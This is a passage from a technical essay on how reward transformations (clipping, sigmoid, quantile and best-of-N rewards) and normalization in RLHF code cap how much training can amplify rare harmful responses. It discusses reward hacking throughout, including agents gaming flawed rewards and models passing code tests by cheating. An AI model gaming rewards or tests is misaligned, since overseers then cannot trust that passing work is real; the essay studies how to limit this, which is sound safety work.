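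Carey also tested the idea on three simulated control tasks with deliberately flawed rewards, training the quantilizers to imitate the top-scoring human demonstrations. Ordinary reinforcement learning gamed the reward in all three. For example, a hopping robot rewarded for leaning forward fell over, and a pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers did better than these agents on every task, but they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. These experiments were small, and the neural networks only approximated the quantilizer, so the results are weak evidence about language models.

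### Caps multiply over several steps

MIRI's announcement also warns that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that density ratios multiply across replies. If a model writes five replies in a conversation and training can make each up to 100 times more likely, it can make the whole exchange up to 10 billion times more likely. A harm that needs all five replies, such as instructions given in stages, could then go from very rare to common even though each reply stays within its cap.

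*Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) gives an example in which this growth has no limit. An agent repeatedly chooses between two actions with rewards 1 and 0, and π0 chooses each with probability 1/2. After training, the agent takes the rewarded action with probability P = 1/(1 + exp(−1/β)), so N rewarded actions in a row become (2P)^N times as likely as under π0. At β = 0.05, P is almost 1, so the density ratio reaches about a million over 20 steps, even though it never exceeds 2 for a single step.

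To limit the harm from a long task, a developer therefore has to cap the total reward for the task. If a share q of π0's complete attempts reach that cap, the ideal tilt over complete attempts makes no attempt more than 1/q times as likely as it was under π0.

### Pass/fail rewards

Automatic tests for code and answer checkers for mathematics usually give a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Such a reward is bounded from the start, with R = 1, and q is simply the pass rate of π0 on the prompt. Passing responses have a shortfall of 0 and failing ones a shortfall of 1, so

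C = 1 / (q + (1−q)·exp(−1/β)).

C is at most the smaller of exp(1/β) and 1/q, and at least half that number. Hard prompts therefore allow the most amplification. At β = 0.1, C is 2 for a prompt with a 50% pass rate and just under 100 for a pass rate of 1%. It is about 6,900 if π0 passes once in 10,000 attempts, and about 21,600 if π0 passes once in a million, which is close to the range cap of 22,000.

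With the same checker, reward range and base rate of cheating, training can amplify cheating much more on problems that π0 rarely solves. Suppose π0 solves a coding problem half of the time and passes the tests by cheating once in 10,000 attempts. Training can at most double the rate of cheating. On a harder problem, where π0 solves the task only once in 10,000 attempts and still cheats once in 10,000, half of all passes are cheats. The tilt doesn't change the proportions among passing responses, so cheating rises to half of all responses as β approaches zero.

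The required β also depends on the pass rate. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) recommends choosing a target pass rate and calculating β from it. A target of 90% requires β of about 0.45 if π0 passes half of the time and about 0.23 if it passes 10% of the time. The density ratio of a passing response is the target divided by the original pass rate, which is 1.8 in the first case and 9 in the second. For a prompt with a pass rate of 0.1%, the same target gives a ratio of 900, so using one target for every prompt produces very uneven caps.

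Some developers reward a model for succeeding at least once in k attempts, because ordinary training tends to improve on problems the model can already solve. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, show that the optimum for this objective is still a tilt by the pass/fail reward, but with β replaced by

β / (k·(1−v)^(k−1)),

where v is the pass rate after training. The mass cap still holds, since it doesn't depend on β. Below it, the objective moves amplification from easy prompts to hard ones. With β = 0.5 and k = 4, the density ratio of a passing response rises from 6.9 to 24 on a prompt with a 1% pass rate, and it falls from 1.8 to 1.2 on a prompt with a 50% pass rate. This is useful for finding rare solutions, but by the argument above it also increases the amplification of cheating on hard problems.

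Even in a tiny model, training can miss the optimum and exceed the mass cap. Dymetman trained a model to write three-token sequences, which pass if the first and last tokens match. About 35% of the original model's sequences passed, so the mass cap was about 2.9. The trained model predicted each token from only the previous one, so it couldn't represent the ideal tilt. At β = 0.1, it put 97% of its probability on a single passing sequence. The original model gave that sequence less than 20%, so its density ratio was more than 4.8.

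### Where to set the ceiling

Reward scores differ a lot from prompt to prompt, so one ceiling for all prompts gives each of them a different q. The ceiling in the worked example is 2.33 points above the average. On a prompt whose responses score 2 points lower overall, only about 8 in a million of π0's responses reach that ceiling. At β = 0.05, C rises from 87 to about 100,000, which allows the one-in-a-million harm to reach a probability of 10%. A ceiling 5 standard deviations above the average allows it to reach about 99%, which is hardly better than having no ceiling.

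A ceiling that is too low limits how much training can improve the model. If the ceiling is at the median, C is at most 2, and training can do no more than avoid the worse half of the responses. If every response reaches the ceiling, all rewards are equal, so the tilt is the same as π0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Choosing a ceiling by its percentile avoids both problems, but the developer has to estimate the percentile separately for each prompt. Matrenok and colleagues do this with 30 reference-model responses per prompt, estimating pass rates for pass/fail rewards and quantiles for graded ones. This took about half an hour for 7,500 math problems, compared with 10 to 12 hours for one training run, and later runs can reuse the samples.

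Thirty responses are too few for a guarantee about rare events. If the true pass rate is 1%, the sample contains no pass 74% of the time, as Matrenok and colleagues calculate. The developer then has no lower bound on q and must fall back on the range cap. Setting a ceiling at the highest of 30 sampled scores has a similar problem. On average, about 3% of π0's responses reach such a ceiling, but on 3% of prompts fewer than one in 1,000 do, so the mass cap exceeds 1,000. These prompts matter most for a worst-case bound, and the developer can't identify them from the sample.

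More samples help. If the developer draws 1,000 responses and sets the ceiling at the tenth-highest score, the true q averages about 1% and falls below 0.5% on only about 3% of prompts, so the mass cap is at most 200 on the rest. At the sampling speed that Matrenok and colleagues report, drawing these samples for their 7,500 problems would take about 17 hours, longer than a training run. The developer could instead draw a tenth as many samples and accept a lower ceiling. The tenth-highest of 100 scores gives a q of about 10% and a cap of roughly 10.

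The samples also have to come from π0. Using the current model's responses would require no extra sampling, but their scores rise during training, so a ceiling recomputed from them rises too. If the model has learned to produce only the top 1% of π0's responses, the 99th percentile of its scores is a level that only one in 10,000 of π0's responses reaches, and the mass cap has grown from 100 to 10,000.

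## What cap do sigmoid, log-sigmoid and quantile rewards give?

Clipping makes the reward flat above a chosen score. Several groups have proposed smoother transformations, usually to reduce reward hacking or simplify training, not to limit density ratios. The formula from the last section, C = 1/E0[exp(−g/β)], still gives the cap if g is the shortfall from the highest value the transformed reward can approach. The papers derive the cap only for best-of-N sampling, but the others follow from the definitions.

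### The log-sigmoid of the centred reward

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, call a response good if a rater would prefer it to some reference response with score r_ref. Under the Bradley-Terry model the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the sigmoid function. They want the trained model to sample from the good responses of π0. By Bayes' rule, such a model gives y a probability proportional to π0(y)·σ(r(y) − r_ref). An exponent of 1/β on the second factor adjusts the strength:

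π0(y)·σ(r(y) − r_ref)^(1/β).

This is the exponential tilt for the reward

u(y) = log σ(r(y) − r_ref),

the log-probability that y beats the reference.

The log-sigmoid gives less and less credit for improving a response that is already good. Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. With the raw reward and β = 1, the tilt multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by 10, although a rater would hardly notice the difference between them. With the log-sigmoid, the factor is 1.01. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 11 billion with the raw reward and 1.09 with the log-sigmoid.

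Subtracting r_ref is essential because a constant shift in the raw reward no longer cancels in the tilt once the reward is transformed nonlinearly. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues set r_ref at the 85th percentile of π0's scores on the same prompt. To estimate this percentile, they sampled 64 responses per prompt, trained models to predict the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and treated the scores as Gaussian.

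The reward u is always below 0 and has no lower limit. With the reference at the 85th percentile, 15% of π0's responses score at least r_ref, and for these σ is at least 1/2. The average of σ^(1/β) under π0 is therefore at least 0.15 × 2^(−1/β), so

C ≤ 2^(1/β) / 0.15.

That is about 6,800 at β = 0.1 and 7 million at β = 0.05.

A hard clip at the same percentile would give a cap of 1/0.15, or 6.7, at any β. The log-sigmoid is a smooth version of that clip, nearly linear well below the reference and nearly flat well above it. But it still rises by log 2, about 0.69, between the reference and the highest scores, and the tilt turns this rise into a factor of 2^(1/β). The cap comes close to the bound if nearly all of π0's responses score about the same as the reference and one extremely rare response scores far higher, as an adversarial string might. If the scores are spread over many points,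 most responses above the reference are on the flat part and the cap approaches 6.7.

Wang and colleagues trained their helpfulness models with β between about 0.02 and 0.14. The bound gives a cap of about 930 at the highest β and 4 × 10^15 at the lowest. For Gaussian scores with a standard deviation of 1, the exact caps are about 110 and 51,000. So the transformation gave real protection against rare harms in the mildest runs and much less in the strongest ones, though how much less can't be determined without knowing the spread of the scores.

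For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used a canned refusal such as "I can't answer that" as the reference. The 0.15 in the bound then becomes the share of π0's responses that score at least as well as the refusal, which could be tiny on a prompt that π0 usually answers harmfully. When they trained for helpfulness and harmlessness together, they added the two transformed rewards. If raters judge the two qualities independently for a given response, the sum is the log-probability that the response is both helpful and harmless. The bound becomes 4^(1/β)/q, where q is the share of π0's responses that score at least as well as the reference on both rewards. They report that the two rewards were anti-correlated under the original model, which makes q smaller than the product of the separate shares.

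### The centred sigmoid

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use the probability itself instead of its logarithm in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. Their method, Preference as Reward, draws M reference responses from π0 and gives a response the average of σ(r − r_ref) over them. They recommend a bounded reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off. They found that very large rewards made it hard for the critic, the network that predicts future reward during training, to learn accurate values, and that high-reward regions were more prone to hacking. A sigmoid is steepest at zero, where centred scores start when the trained model is still identical to π0.

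The reward lies between 0 and 1, so the range cap is exp(1/β). Its average under π0 allows a better bound. For any two responses, the probability that the first beats the second and the probability that the second beats the first add up to 1. If both come from π0, each probability must average one half. The average shortfall is then also one half, and the mean cap from the last section gives

C ≤ exp(1/(2β)).

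This bound is 148 at β = 0.1 and 22,000 at β = 0.05. For Gaussian scores with a standard deviation of 1, the exact caps are about 35 and 240.

The calculation assumes the developer averages over all of π0's responses. Fu and colleagues found that a single reference response (M = 1) was enough for good performance, but the mean reward then depends on which response the developer drew. Suppose the scores are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and the reference scores two standard deviations above the average. The mean reward is then about 0.16, and at β = 0.1 the mean cap rises from 148 to about 4,700. Only the range cap of 22,000 is guaranteed for every possible reference.

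When scores are widely spread, each sigmoid is close to 1 if the response scores higher than the reference and close to 0 if it scores lower. With many references, the reward then approaches the share of π0's responses that score lower than the response being rewarded.

### The quantile reward

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) defines the quantile reward of a response y as the proportion of π0's responses to the same prompt that score no higher than y. The best response gets 1 and a median response gets 0.5, whatever their raw scores.

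Matrenok and colleagues chose the quantile reward because it makes the partition function Z easy to calculate. Knowing Z gives the ideal density ratio of each response, exp(r(y)/β)/Z, so a developer can train the model towards that ratio by ordinary regression, one response at a time. Z is hard to estimate from raw rewards. For a Gaussian reward with standard deviation 1 and β = 0.1, they calculate that a usable estimate would take around 10^40 samples per prompt, because extremely rare high scores dominate the average.

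Ranks avoid the problem. If scores have no ties, exactly a share t of π0's responses have a quantile reward of at most t, for every t between 0 and 1. The reward is therefore uniformly distributed under π0, and

Z = ∫ exp(t/β) dt = β·(exp(1/β) − 1),

with the integral running from 0 to 1. The highest reward is 1, so the cap is

C = exp(1/β)/Z = 1 / (β·(1 − exp(−1/β))),

which is 1/β to a very close approximation when β is 0.1 or less. The exponential dependence on 1/β has disappeared. A reward with the same range of 1 could have a cap as large as exp(1/β), but only if nearly all of π0's responses scored near the bottom. With a uniform distribution there are always some responses just below the top, and they share the gain.

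Matrenok and colleagues trained with β between 0.0001 and 0.1. Even the smallest β caps amplification at a factor of 10,000, which limits a one-in-a-million harm to 1%. Their best results on general chat came at β = 0.0003, where the cap is about 3,300. Training raises the probability of only the top 23% of π0's responses at β = 0.1, and of less than the top 1% at β = 0.001.

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) arrive at nearly the same reward in *InfAlign*, but from a different goal. Developers often judge a trained model by its win rate, the share of comparisons in which its response beats one from π0. A policy's average quantile reward equals this win rate, so maximizing the win rate under a KL penalty means training on quantile rewards. Strictly increasing changes to the raw scores don't affect the quantiles, so a heavy upper tail doesn't either. For the same reason, the cap and the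 KL divergence of the optimum depend only on β, not on the model, the prompt or the reward model, so a developer can calculate both before training.

How ties are counted can change the cap considerably. Balashankar and colleagues count a tie as half a win, while Matrenok and colleagues count it as a full one. For a pass/fail reward on a prompt that π0 solves 1% of the time, counting ties fully gives a pass 1 and a failure 0.99, because every failure ties with all the others. At β = 0.1 the cap is 1.1, so training hardly reinforces the correct answers. If ties count half, a pass gets 0.995 and a failure 0.495. This gap of one half is the same for every pass rate, and the cap is 60. As passes become rarer, the cap rises to 148, the same bound as for the centred sigmoid. The cap is at most 1/β if ties count fully, but can exceed it if they count half.

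### The log-quantile reward and best-of-N sampling

Taking the logarithm of the quantile gives a reward that is 0 for the best response and falls without limit towards the worst. Write F for the quantile. The partition function is the average of F^(1/β), and since F is uniform,

Z = ∫ t^(1/β) dt = β/(1 + β).

The highest value of exp(u/β) is 1, so the cap is 1/Z, or exactly 1 + 1/β. The density ratio of a response is

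(1 + 1/β)·F^(1/β).

With N = 1 + 1/β, this equals N·F^(N−1), which is also the density ratio of best-of-N sampling. The winning response can come from any of the N draws, and the other N − 1 all score lower with probability F^(N−1). *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves the formula for continuous scores and uses it to relate best-of-N to the exponential tilt. Keeping the best of 21 responses therefore has the same effect as ideal training on log-quantile rewards at β = 0.05.

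Two groups turned this into a training method to get best-of-N quality from a single sample. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, derive the log-quantile reward with β = 1/(N−1). Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, start from a slightly different objective and derive a lower bound on it that has the same reward and penalty. Both groups point out that the reward ignores the scale of the raw scores, and Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes it more robust to reward hacking. They also observe that the logarithm puts more weight on avoiding bad responses than on finding excellent ones.

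For best-of-N, the cap holds however the reward model ranks the responses, even if it ranks harmful ones first. The output must be one of N samples from π0, and the probability that a given response is among them is at most N times its original probability. So a harm that occurs in one in a million outputs from π0 can occur in at most N in a million after best-of-N. The same limit applies to any rule for choosing among the samples, including the soft best-of-N that Aminian and colleagues analyse, which picks a sample at random with higher-scoring ones more likely.

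The quantile reward without the logarithm also has a close counterpart in sampling, called *Best-of-Poisson*. It sets the number of samples to 1 plus a Poisson variable with mean μ. The density ratio is then (1 + μF)·exp(−μ(1 − F)), which is at most 1 + μ. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces this method and finds that its reward almost exactly matches that of an exponential tilt at the same KL.

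### Other functions of the rank

Using ranks doesn't guarantee a cap. Matrenok and colleagues also consider passing the quantile through the inverse of the normal distribution function, which makes the rewards exactly Gaussian under π0. Z is then finite, at exp(1/(2β²)), so their regression method still works. But the density ratio has no maximum, because this is the Gaussian case from the second section. The table below gives the caps for continuous scores. The first two rows are upper bounds for any score distribution, and the next two are exact.

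| Transformed reward | Cap | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid, reference at 85th percentile | 2^(1/β)/0.15 | 6,800 | 7 million | about 10^61 |
| Centred sigmoid, averaged over π0 | exp(1/(2β)) | 148 | 22,000 | about 10^43 |
| Quantile | about 1/β | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| Log-quantile (best-of-N) | 1 + 1/β | 11 | 21 | 201 |
| Inverse-normal quantile | none | none | none | none |

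The quantile and log-quantile caps are almost the same because, at small β, only the slope of the function near the top matters. Applying a smooth increasing function f to the quantile t gives a cap of about f′(1)/β when β is small, because almost all of Z then comes from quantiles near 1, where f is nearly linear. Both t and log t have a slope of 1 at t = 1, while t² has a slope of 2, which doubles the cap. Matrenok and colleagues prove that all such functions lead to the same optimal policy in the limit of small β, once β is rescaled by the slope.

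A steep function can make the cap very large again. Balashankar and colleagues chose exp(10t) for models whose users will run best-of-4 on the outputs. Its slope at the top is about 220,000, so the cap at β = 0.05 is 4.4 million unless the developer rescales the reward. Running best-of-4 afterwards can multiply density ratios by up to another factor of 4. To protect against attackers who sample repeatedly and keep the worst response, they chose −exp(−10t), which is steep at the bottom and almost flat at the top. Its cap at β = 0.05 is only 1.6, because training mainly removes probability from the lowest-ranked responses and spreads it over all the rest.

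### Comparing caps at equal KL

The table compares the rewards at equal β, but they don't optimize the policy equally strongly at equal β. A log-sigmoid reward levels off where the raw reward keeps rising, so the same β moves the policy less. To reach similar KL divergences on helpfulness, Wang and colleagues used β of 0.09–0.29 for the raw reward and 0.02–0.14 for the transformed one. In one experiment, Amini and colleagues compared raw-reward training at β = 0.05 with their best-of-N objective at N = 100, which corresponds to β of about 0.01. So a transformation could appear to have a small cap only because it weakens training.

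Comparing caps at the same KL is fairer. A policy's cap C is at least exp(KL), because KL is an average of log density ratios and none of them exceeds log C. A quantilizer's cap equals exp(KL), because it gives all of its responses the same density ratio.

For any tilt, the KL divergence is the average reward under π* divided by β, minus log Z. Under the optimum for the quantile reward, the average quantile is about 1 − β, so

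KL ≈ (1 − β)/β − (log β + 1/β) = log(1/β) − 1.

Since C is 1/β, it equals e·exp(KL), about 2.7 times the minimum. For best-of-N, the standard formula KL = log N − (N−1)/N gives nearly the same factor. This formula assumes that each response is unlikely. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula is only an upper bound in general, and gives an example in which the KL never exceeds log 2 however many samples one draws. When π0 gives the best response a probability of one half, no method can more than double that probability.

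Including the sigmoid rewards in the comparison requires assuming a distribution of scores. The next table uses Gaussian scores with a standard deviation of 1, with β adjusted so that every optimum has a KL of 2.

| Reward | β | Cap | Most harm if p is one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, clipped at the 86th percentile | near 0 | 7.4 | 7.4 in a million |
| Log-quantile | 0.055 | 19 | 19 in a million |
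| Quantile | 0.05 | 20 | 20 in a million |
| Log-sigmoid, reference at 85th percentile | 0.16 | 85 | 85 in a million |
| Centred sigmoid | 0.06 | 130 | 130 in a million |
| Raw score or inverse-normal quantile | 0.5 | none | 0.3% |

At this moderate strength, all the bounded rewards do much better than the raw score, and the differences between them are far smaller than those in the previous table. The differences grow with stronger optimization. At β = 0.005, the centred sigmoid has a KL of about 9.7 and a cap of about 1.5 million, while a quantile reward with the same KL has a cap of about 43,000. The quantile results hold for any continuous distribution of scores, but the sigmoid results depend on the spread of the scores, which a developer would have to measure on each prompt.

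### Estimating quantiles from samples

Nobody can calculate exact quantiles for a language model, so developers estimate them by drawing n responses from π0 and counting how many score no higher than the new response. Balashankar and colleagues used 100 samples per prompt, Sessa and colleagues used 16 in a summarization experiment, and Matrenok and colleagues used 1 to 20.

All responses that score at least as high as the best sample get an estimated quantile of 1, however much their true ranks differ. With 100 samples, a response in the top 1% and one in the top 0.01% usually get the same reward. The estimate therefore acts like a clip at the highest sampled score. When β is well below 1/n, the optimum puts nearly all of its probability on the tied responses, and C is close to 1 divided by the share of π0's responses in that group.

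As with the ceiling at the highest of 30 scores in the last section, this share is far below its average on some prompts. It falls below 1/c on roughly n/c of prompts, for any c much larger than n. With a single sample, the quantile reward becomes a pass/fail reward for beating one random response, and the cap is at most 2 on half of the prompts and above about 100 on 1% of them. Using more samples makes large caps more common, since the best of many samples sets a higher ceiling.

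At larger β, more samples do help, because the cap then depends on the shape of the distribution and not only on the top group. Balashankar and colleagues apply a standard inequality to show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error of every estimated quantile on a prompt is at most

√(log(2/δ) / (2n)).

With 100 samples and δ = 5%, this error bound is 0.136. An error of that size can multiply the cap by at most exp(0.136/β), which raises it from 10 to 39 at β = 0.1 and from 20 to about 300 at β = 0.05. At β = 0.005 the inequality is too loose to be useful, but the size of the tied group gives a better limit. With 95% probability the group contains at least one in 1,950 of π0's responses, so the cap is at most 1,950 at any β. On the remaining 5% of prompts, the only guarantee is a cap of exp(1/β).

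Tests of whether a sample is large enough can miss this problem. Amini and colleagues compared estimates from smaller samples with estimates from 600 samples on 5,000 prompts. A statistical test found a difference on 1.1% of prompts with 100 samples and on none with 250. But the test measures the largest gap anywhere between the two distributions. An estimate could pass it and still be wrong by a factor of 10 about how rare the top scores are, because such an error changes the estimated quantiles by less than a percentage point. Small errors also matter more as N grows. At N = 101, lowering a response's quantile from 1 to 0.99 reduces its weight by almost two thirds.

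The regression method of Matrenok and colleagues uses the formula for Z instead of the value that fits the estimated quantiles. This keeps every response's target density ratio at or below 1/β, even if the sample is unlucky. However, the target probabilities may not sum to 1. If the tied group is smaller than expected, they sum to less than 1, and the objective does not determine which responses receive the remaining probability.

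### Updating the reference

Once a model has improved well beyond π0, nearly all of its responses have quantiles close to 1, so the reward gives it little to learn from. Matrenok and colleagues suggest training in rounds, using the latest model as the new reference each time. They show that with a fixed reward, k rounds at β have the same optimum as one round at β/k. Ten rounds at β = 0.1 therefore have a cap of 100 if the developer keeps measuring quantiles against the original π0.

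If the developer recalculates the quantiles against each new reference, the caps multiply instead, as they do for a ceiling recomputed from the current model. After ten rounds the cap is 10 billion. Sessa and colleagues use this growth deliberately. Best-of-N applied to a best-of-N policy is the same as best-of-N² on the original, so they repeatedly train towards best-of-2 of a moving reference and avoid choosing a large N in advance. After ten full rounds of this, the cap is 1,024. A developer who trains this way has to fix the number of rounds to have any cap relative to the original model.

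## Do the clipping and normalization used in practice give a useful bound?

Most training code subtracts a mean from the reward, divides by a standard deviation or clips extreme scores, usually to keep training stable. These steps are simpler than taking quantiles, but only some of them cap the density ratio, and the cap can still be far too large to be useful.

### A test for the reward range

Going by R and β alone, training can multiply the odds of harm by up to exp(R/β). The bound on the probability of harm reaches one half when R/β is about ln(1/p), so the range gives a useful bound only if

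R/β < ln(1/p).

For a base harm rate of one in a million, the right-hand side is 13.8. Passing the test only keeps the bound under 50%. R/β must be under 9.2 to keep the bound below 1%, and under 4.6 to keep it below one in 10,000.

Raw Bradley-Terry scores are hard to fit within the test's limit because the difference between two scores determines how often raters prefer one response to the other. At β = 0.05, the test allows a range of 0.69 points, which means raters prefer the best possible response to the worst only 67% of the time. At β = 0.02, it allows 0.28 points, or 57%. A reward model that can tell good responses from bad ones has a much wider range.

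A recipe that fails this test may still have a small cap, because the mean and mass caps can be far below exp(R/β). But those caps depend on how π0's responses score on each prompt, whereas the test requires only the recipe's R and β.

### Centring and scaling

Centring subtracts the same number from every score, which changes neither the range of the reward nor the optimal policy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) shifts the reward for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, so that human-written demonstrations average zero. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), which reproduces earlier OpenAI work on summarization, does the same. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is the reinforcement learning algorithm used in most of the recipes below.

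Centring matters only if a later step refers to a particular score. The summarization recipe has such a step, which gives −1 to any summary that lacks an end-of-text marker, regardless of its reward model score. Since the reward models' lowest scores on validation data averaged between −3.0 and −5.5, an unfinished summary could outrank a bad finished one. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, a documentation page for the TRL training library, recommends subtracting a fixed penalty instead. Replacing the score with a constant is better for a bound, because the RLHF Book warns that truncated answers receive unpredictable scores, and subtracting a fixed penalty leaves them just as unpredictable.

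*Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) reports that most open-source PPO code goes further and converts scores to z-scores, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation s. If s is fixed, this only multiplies the effective β by s. The z-score has no upper limit if the raw score had none. Only min-max scaling puts all rewards between 0 and 1, although the RLHF Book describes normalization in general this way.

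Z-scores do have a limit within a single batch, because an outlier inflates the standard deviation that it's divided by. Among n responses, no two z-scores can differ by more than √(2n). For a batch of 512, this limit is 32, which gives R/β = 3,200 at β = 0.01.

The effect of scaling also depends on whether the code applies it before or after adding the KL penalty. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) lists both variants among the differences between PPO implementations. Some implementations normalize only the reward model's score, which changes the effective β. Others whiten the per-token rewards, which already include the KL penalty, by rescaling them to a common standard deviation. This scales the score and the penalty equally, so the effective β stays the same.

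The same paper notes that when code adjusts β during training to hold a target KL, the final value is often lost. The normalization constants may also be unknown. If either is missing, nobody can calculate R/β for the finished model. *VinePPO* (2024), a paper on training models to reason, observes that recent implementations typically don't adjust β this way, which at least makes the calculation possible.

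Experiments suggest that scaling alone adds no protection. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) compared PPO runs that divided rewards by a running standard deviation with runs that did not, and training followed the same pattern in both.

### Fixed clipping

Clipping at a fixed value gives a bound. *rloo trainer*, a page on another of TRL's training algorithms, lists a clipping range as an option, but the code clips only if the developer sets one.

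The protection from clipping depends on how often π0's responses reach the ceiling. The 1B reward model in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* gave validation summaries an average score of 2.1, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Suppose π0's responses to some prompt had Gaussian scores with this mean and standard deviation. With a ceiling of 5, which Fu and colleagues used in one run, about 4% of responses would reach it, and the mass cap would be about 25. With a ceiling of 10, about one response in a million would reach it, and the mass cap would be about a million. So a wide clip that only affects extreme outliers does almost nothing to limit rare harms. The range cap doesn't help either, because clipping between −10 and 10 at β = 0.05 gives R/β = 400.

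### Statistics that follow the policy

A ceiling recomputed from the current model's responses rises during training, as the third section noted, and so does a ceiling based on running statistics. One method that Fu and colleagues compared clips the reward to between μ − s and μ + s, where μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation. The range is only 2s wide at any moment, but it moves up as μ rises.

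Suppose the scores on a prompt are Gaussian under π0 with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and β = 0.005. If the developer recomputes the window each time the policy reaches its optimum, the ceiling changes as follows.

| Window | Ceiling | Share of π0's responses that reach it | Mass cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 16% | 6 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.4% | 41 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 0.36% | 280 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 0.05% | 1,900 |
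| 5 | 3.8 | 0.007% | 13,000 |

By the fifth window, a harm with a base rate of one in a million can reach 1.3%, and the growth continues. The run has no fixed objective that a cap could apply to. For example, a response that scores 1.5 gets the highest possible reward in the first window and the lowest possible in the third. An average over the run's whole history rises more slowly, but it still rises.

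The window may also widen when the developer most needs it to stay narrow. *Secrets of RLHF* found that the distribution of reward scores stayed the same while training was stable, then grew a long tail once the model had collapsed into repetitive high-scoring patterns. A long upper tail raises both μ and s. The paper's recommended recipe, PPO-max, normalizes and clips with historical means and variances, so it could have this problem. In experiments by Fu and colleagues, neither standardizing nor clipping to a running window prevented reward hacking.

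If the developer instead freezes the statistics of π0, the cap in the example stays at about 6.

Min-max scaling by running extremes maps a score r to (r − r_min)/(r_max − r_min), where r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest scores seen so far. The range between them can only grow, and as it does, each raw point adds less reward. At β = 0.005, with scores so far between −5 and 8, the effective β in raw points is 0.065. If the model then finds a response that scores 40, the effective β rises to 0.225. Min-max scaling therefore weakens the optimization when scores move far outside their earlier range, which may be why it held up better than the running window in the same experiments.

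It still doesn't give a useful guarantee. The response with the record score has a reward of 1, while a response with a raw score of 2 now has a reward of 0.16. At β = 0.005, the tilt multiplies the odds of the first response relative to the second by exp(169).

### Where the limit goes in the objective

Even a sound limit gives the bound only if the developer applies it to the reward of each complete response, before subtracting the full KL penalty.

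Suppose the code subtracts the penalty first and then clips the total to between −5 and 5, with β = 0.05. If a response has a raw score of 11 and a probability of 10^−50 under π0, a policy that always gives it has a penalty of 5.8. This leaves 5.2, which the code clips to 5, the maximum total. In general, a response with score r above 5 can have a density ratio of exp((r − 5)/β) and still get the maximum total, so the ratio is unbounded if r has no maximum. The total also can't fall below −5, however large the penalty grows. PPO-max uses the right order, clipping the reward before applying the penalty.

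It is easy to get the order of clipping and KL subtraction wrong in code that combines the reward and the KL penalty into one number. Hugging Face's *RLOO Trainer* describes an algorithm that subtracts β times the KL estimate from the reward, then uses the result to compute advantages, which determine which responses training reinforces. The clipping option mentioned above acts "before computing advantages", which could mean before or after the KL subtraction, so a developer who relies on the option has to check the code.

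Limiting the reward at each step also gives only a weak bound, because the caps multiply over steps. If the reward at each step has a range of R, a response of T steps has a cap of exp(T·R/β). Standard RLHF avoids this by giving the reward once, at the end of the response, as described in *OpenRLHF* (2024), a paper on a widely used training library. *Segmenting Text* rewards each segment of a response. With β = 0.05 and ten segments that each earn between 0 and 1, the exponent rises from 20 to 200 if the objective adds the segment rewards.

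Even centring can change the optimum when the code applies it to each segment or token. Subtracting 0.5 from every segment's score lowers the total reward by 2 points for a response of four segments and by 5 points for a response of ten, so it penalizes length. *Segmenting Text* finds that average scores vary with position, since opening segments tend to be greetings with low scores, and it fits a separate mean and standard deviation for each position. This is suitable for stabilizing training, but it changes which responses the objective favours.

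Fu and colleagues prove a stability result that illustrates how loose a per-step limit is. If every token's reward is between −1 and 1, the variance of the total discounted reward is at most 1/(1−γ)², where γ is the discount factor. They trained with γ = 0.999, which makes this bound one million. Their method bounds the total reward much more tightly than the theorem implies, because it gives the sigmoid reward only once per response.

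Extra reward terms also count towards R. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) trains a model to reason at length and argues that the KL penalty discourages long responses, since every token adds to it, so it adds an exploration reward that favours longer ones. Any such bonus increases R by up to its maximum value. For example, one of Hugging Face's sample reward functions returns the number of tokens. Even scaled down to 0.001 points per token, it would add about 33 to R when responses can run to 32,768 tokens, while a correct answer might be worth 1.

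Adding several bounded rewards has a similar effect, because their ranges add up and so their caps multiply. The sum of two rewards between 0 and 1 has a cap of exp(2/β), the square of the cap for one. Taking a weighted average instead, with weights that sum to 1, keeps R at 1.

Some code changes the KL penalty but not the reward. *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*, part of the documentation for verl, another open-source library, lists several formulas for the KL term, including the absolute value and the square of the log ratio. Suppose a response has a base probability of one in a million and its improbability is spread evenly over 1,000 tokens. The ordinary penalty for always giving this response is 13.8·β. If the code instead uses half the squared log ratio for each token, the penalty is only about 0.1·β. In real text the improbability is spread less evenly, but the bound exp(R/β) still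 doesn't hold for a penalty like this.

Kwa and colleagues consider the last misplaced limit, a sigmoid applied to the average reward instead of to each response's reward. In the heavy-tailed example from the second section, a policy raised the average reward by 15 points by giving an extreme response once in 100,000 times, at a KL of 0.0003. The sigmoid of that average is above 0.999999, so the policy is almost optimal under this objective, even though nearly all its responses are no better or worse than before. Applying the sigmoid to each response's reward would remove the incentive for such rare extreme responses, because one response in 100,000 could then add at most 0.00001 to the average.

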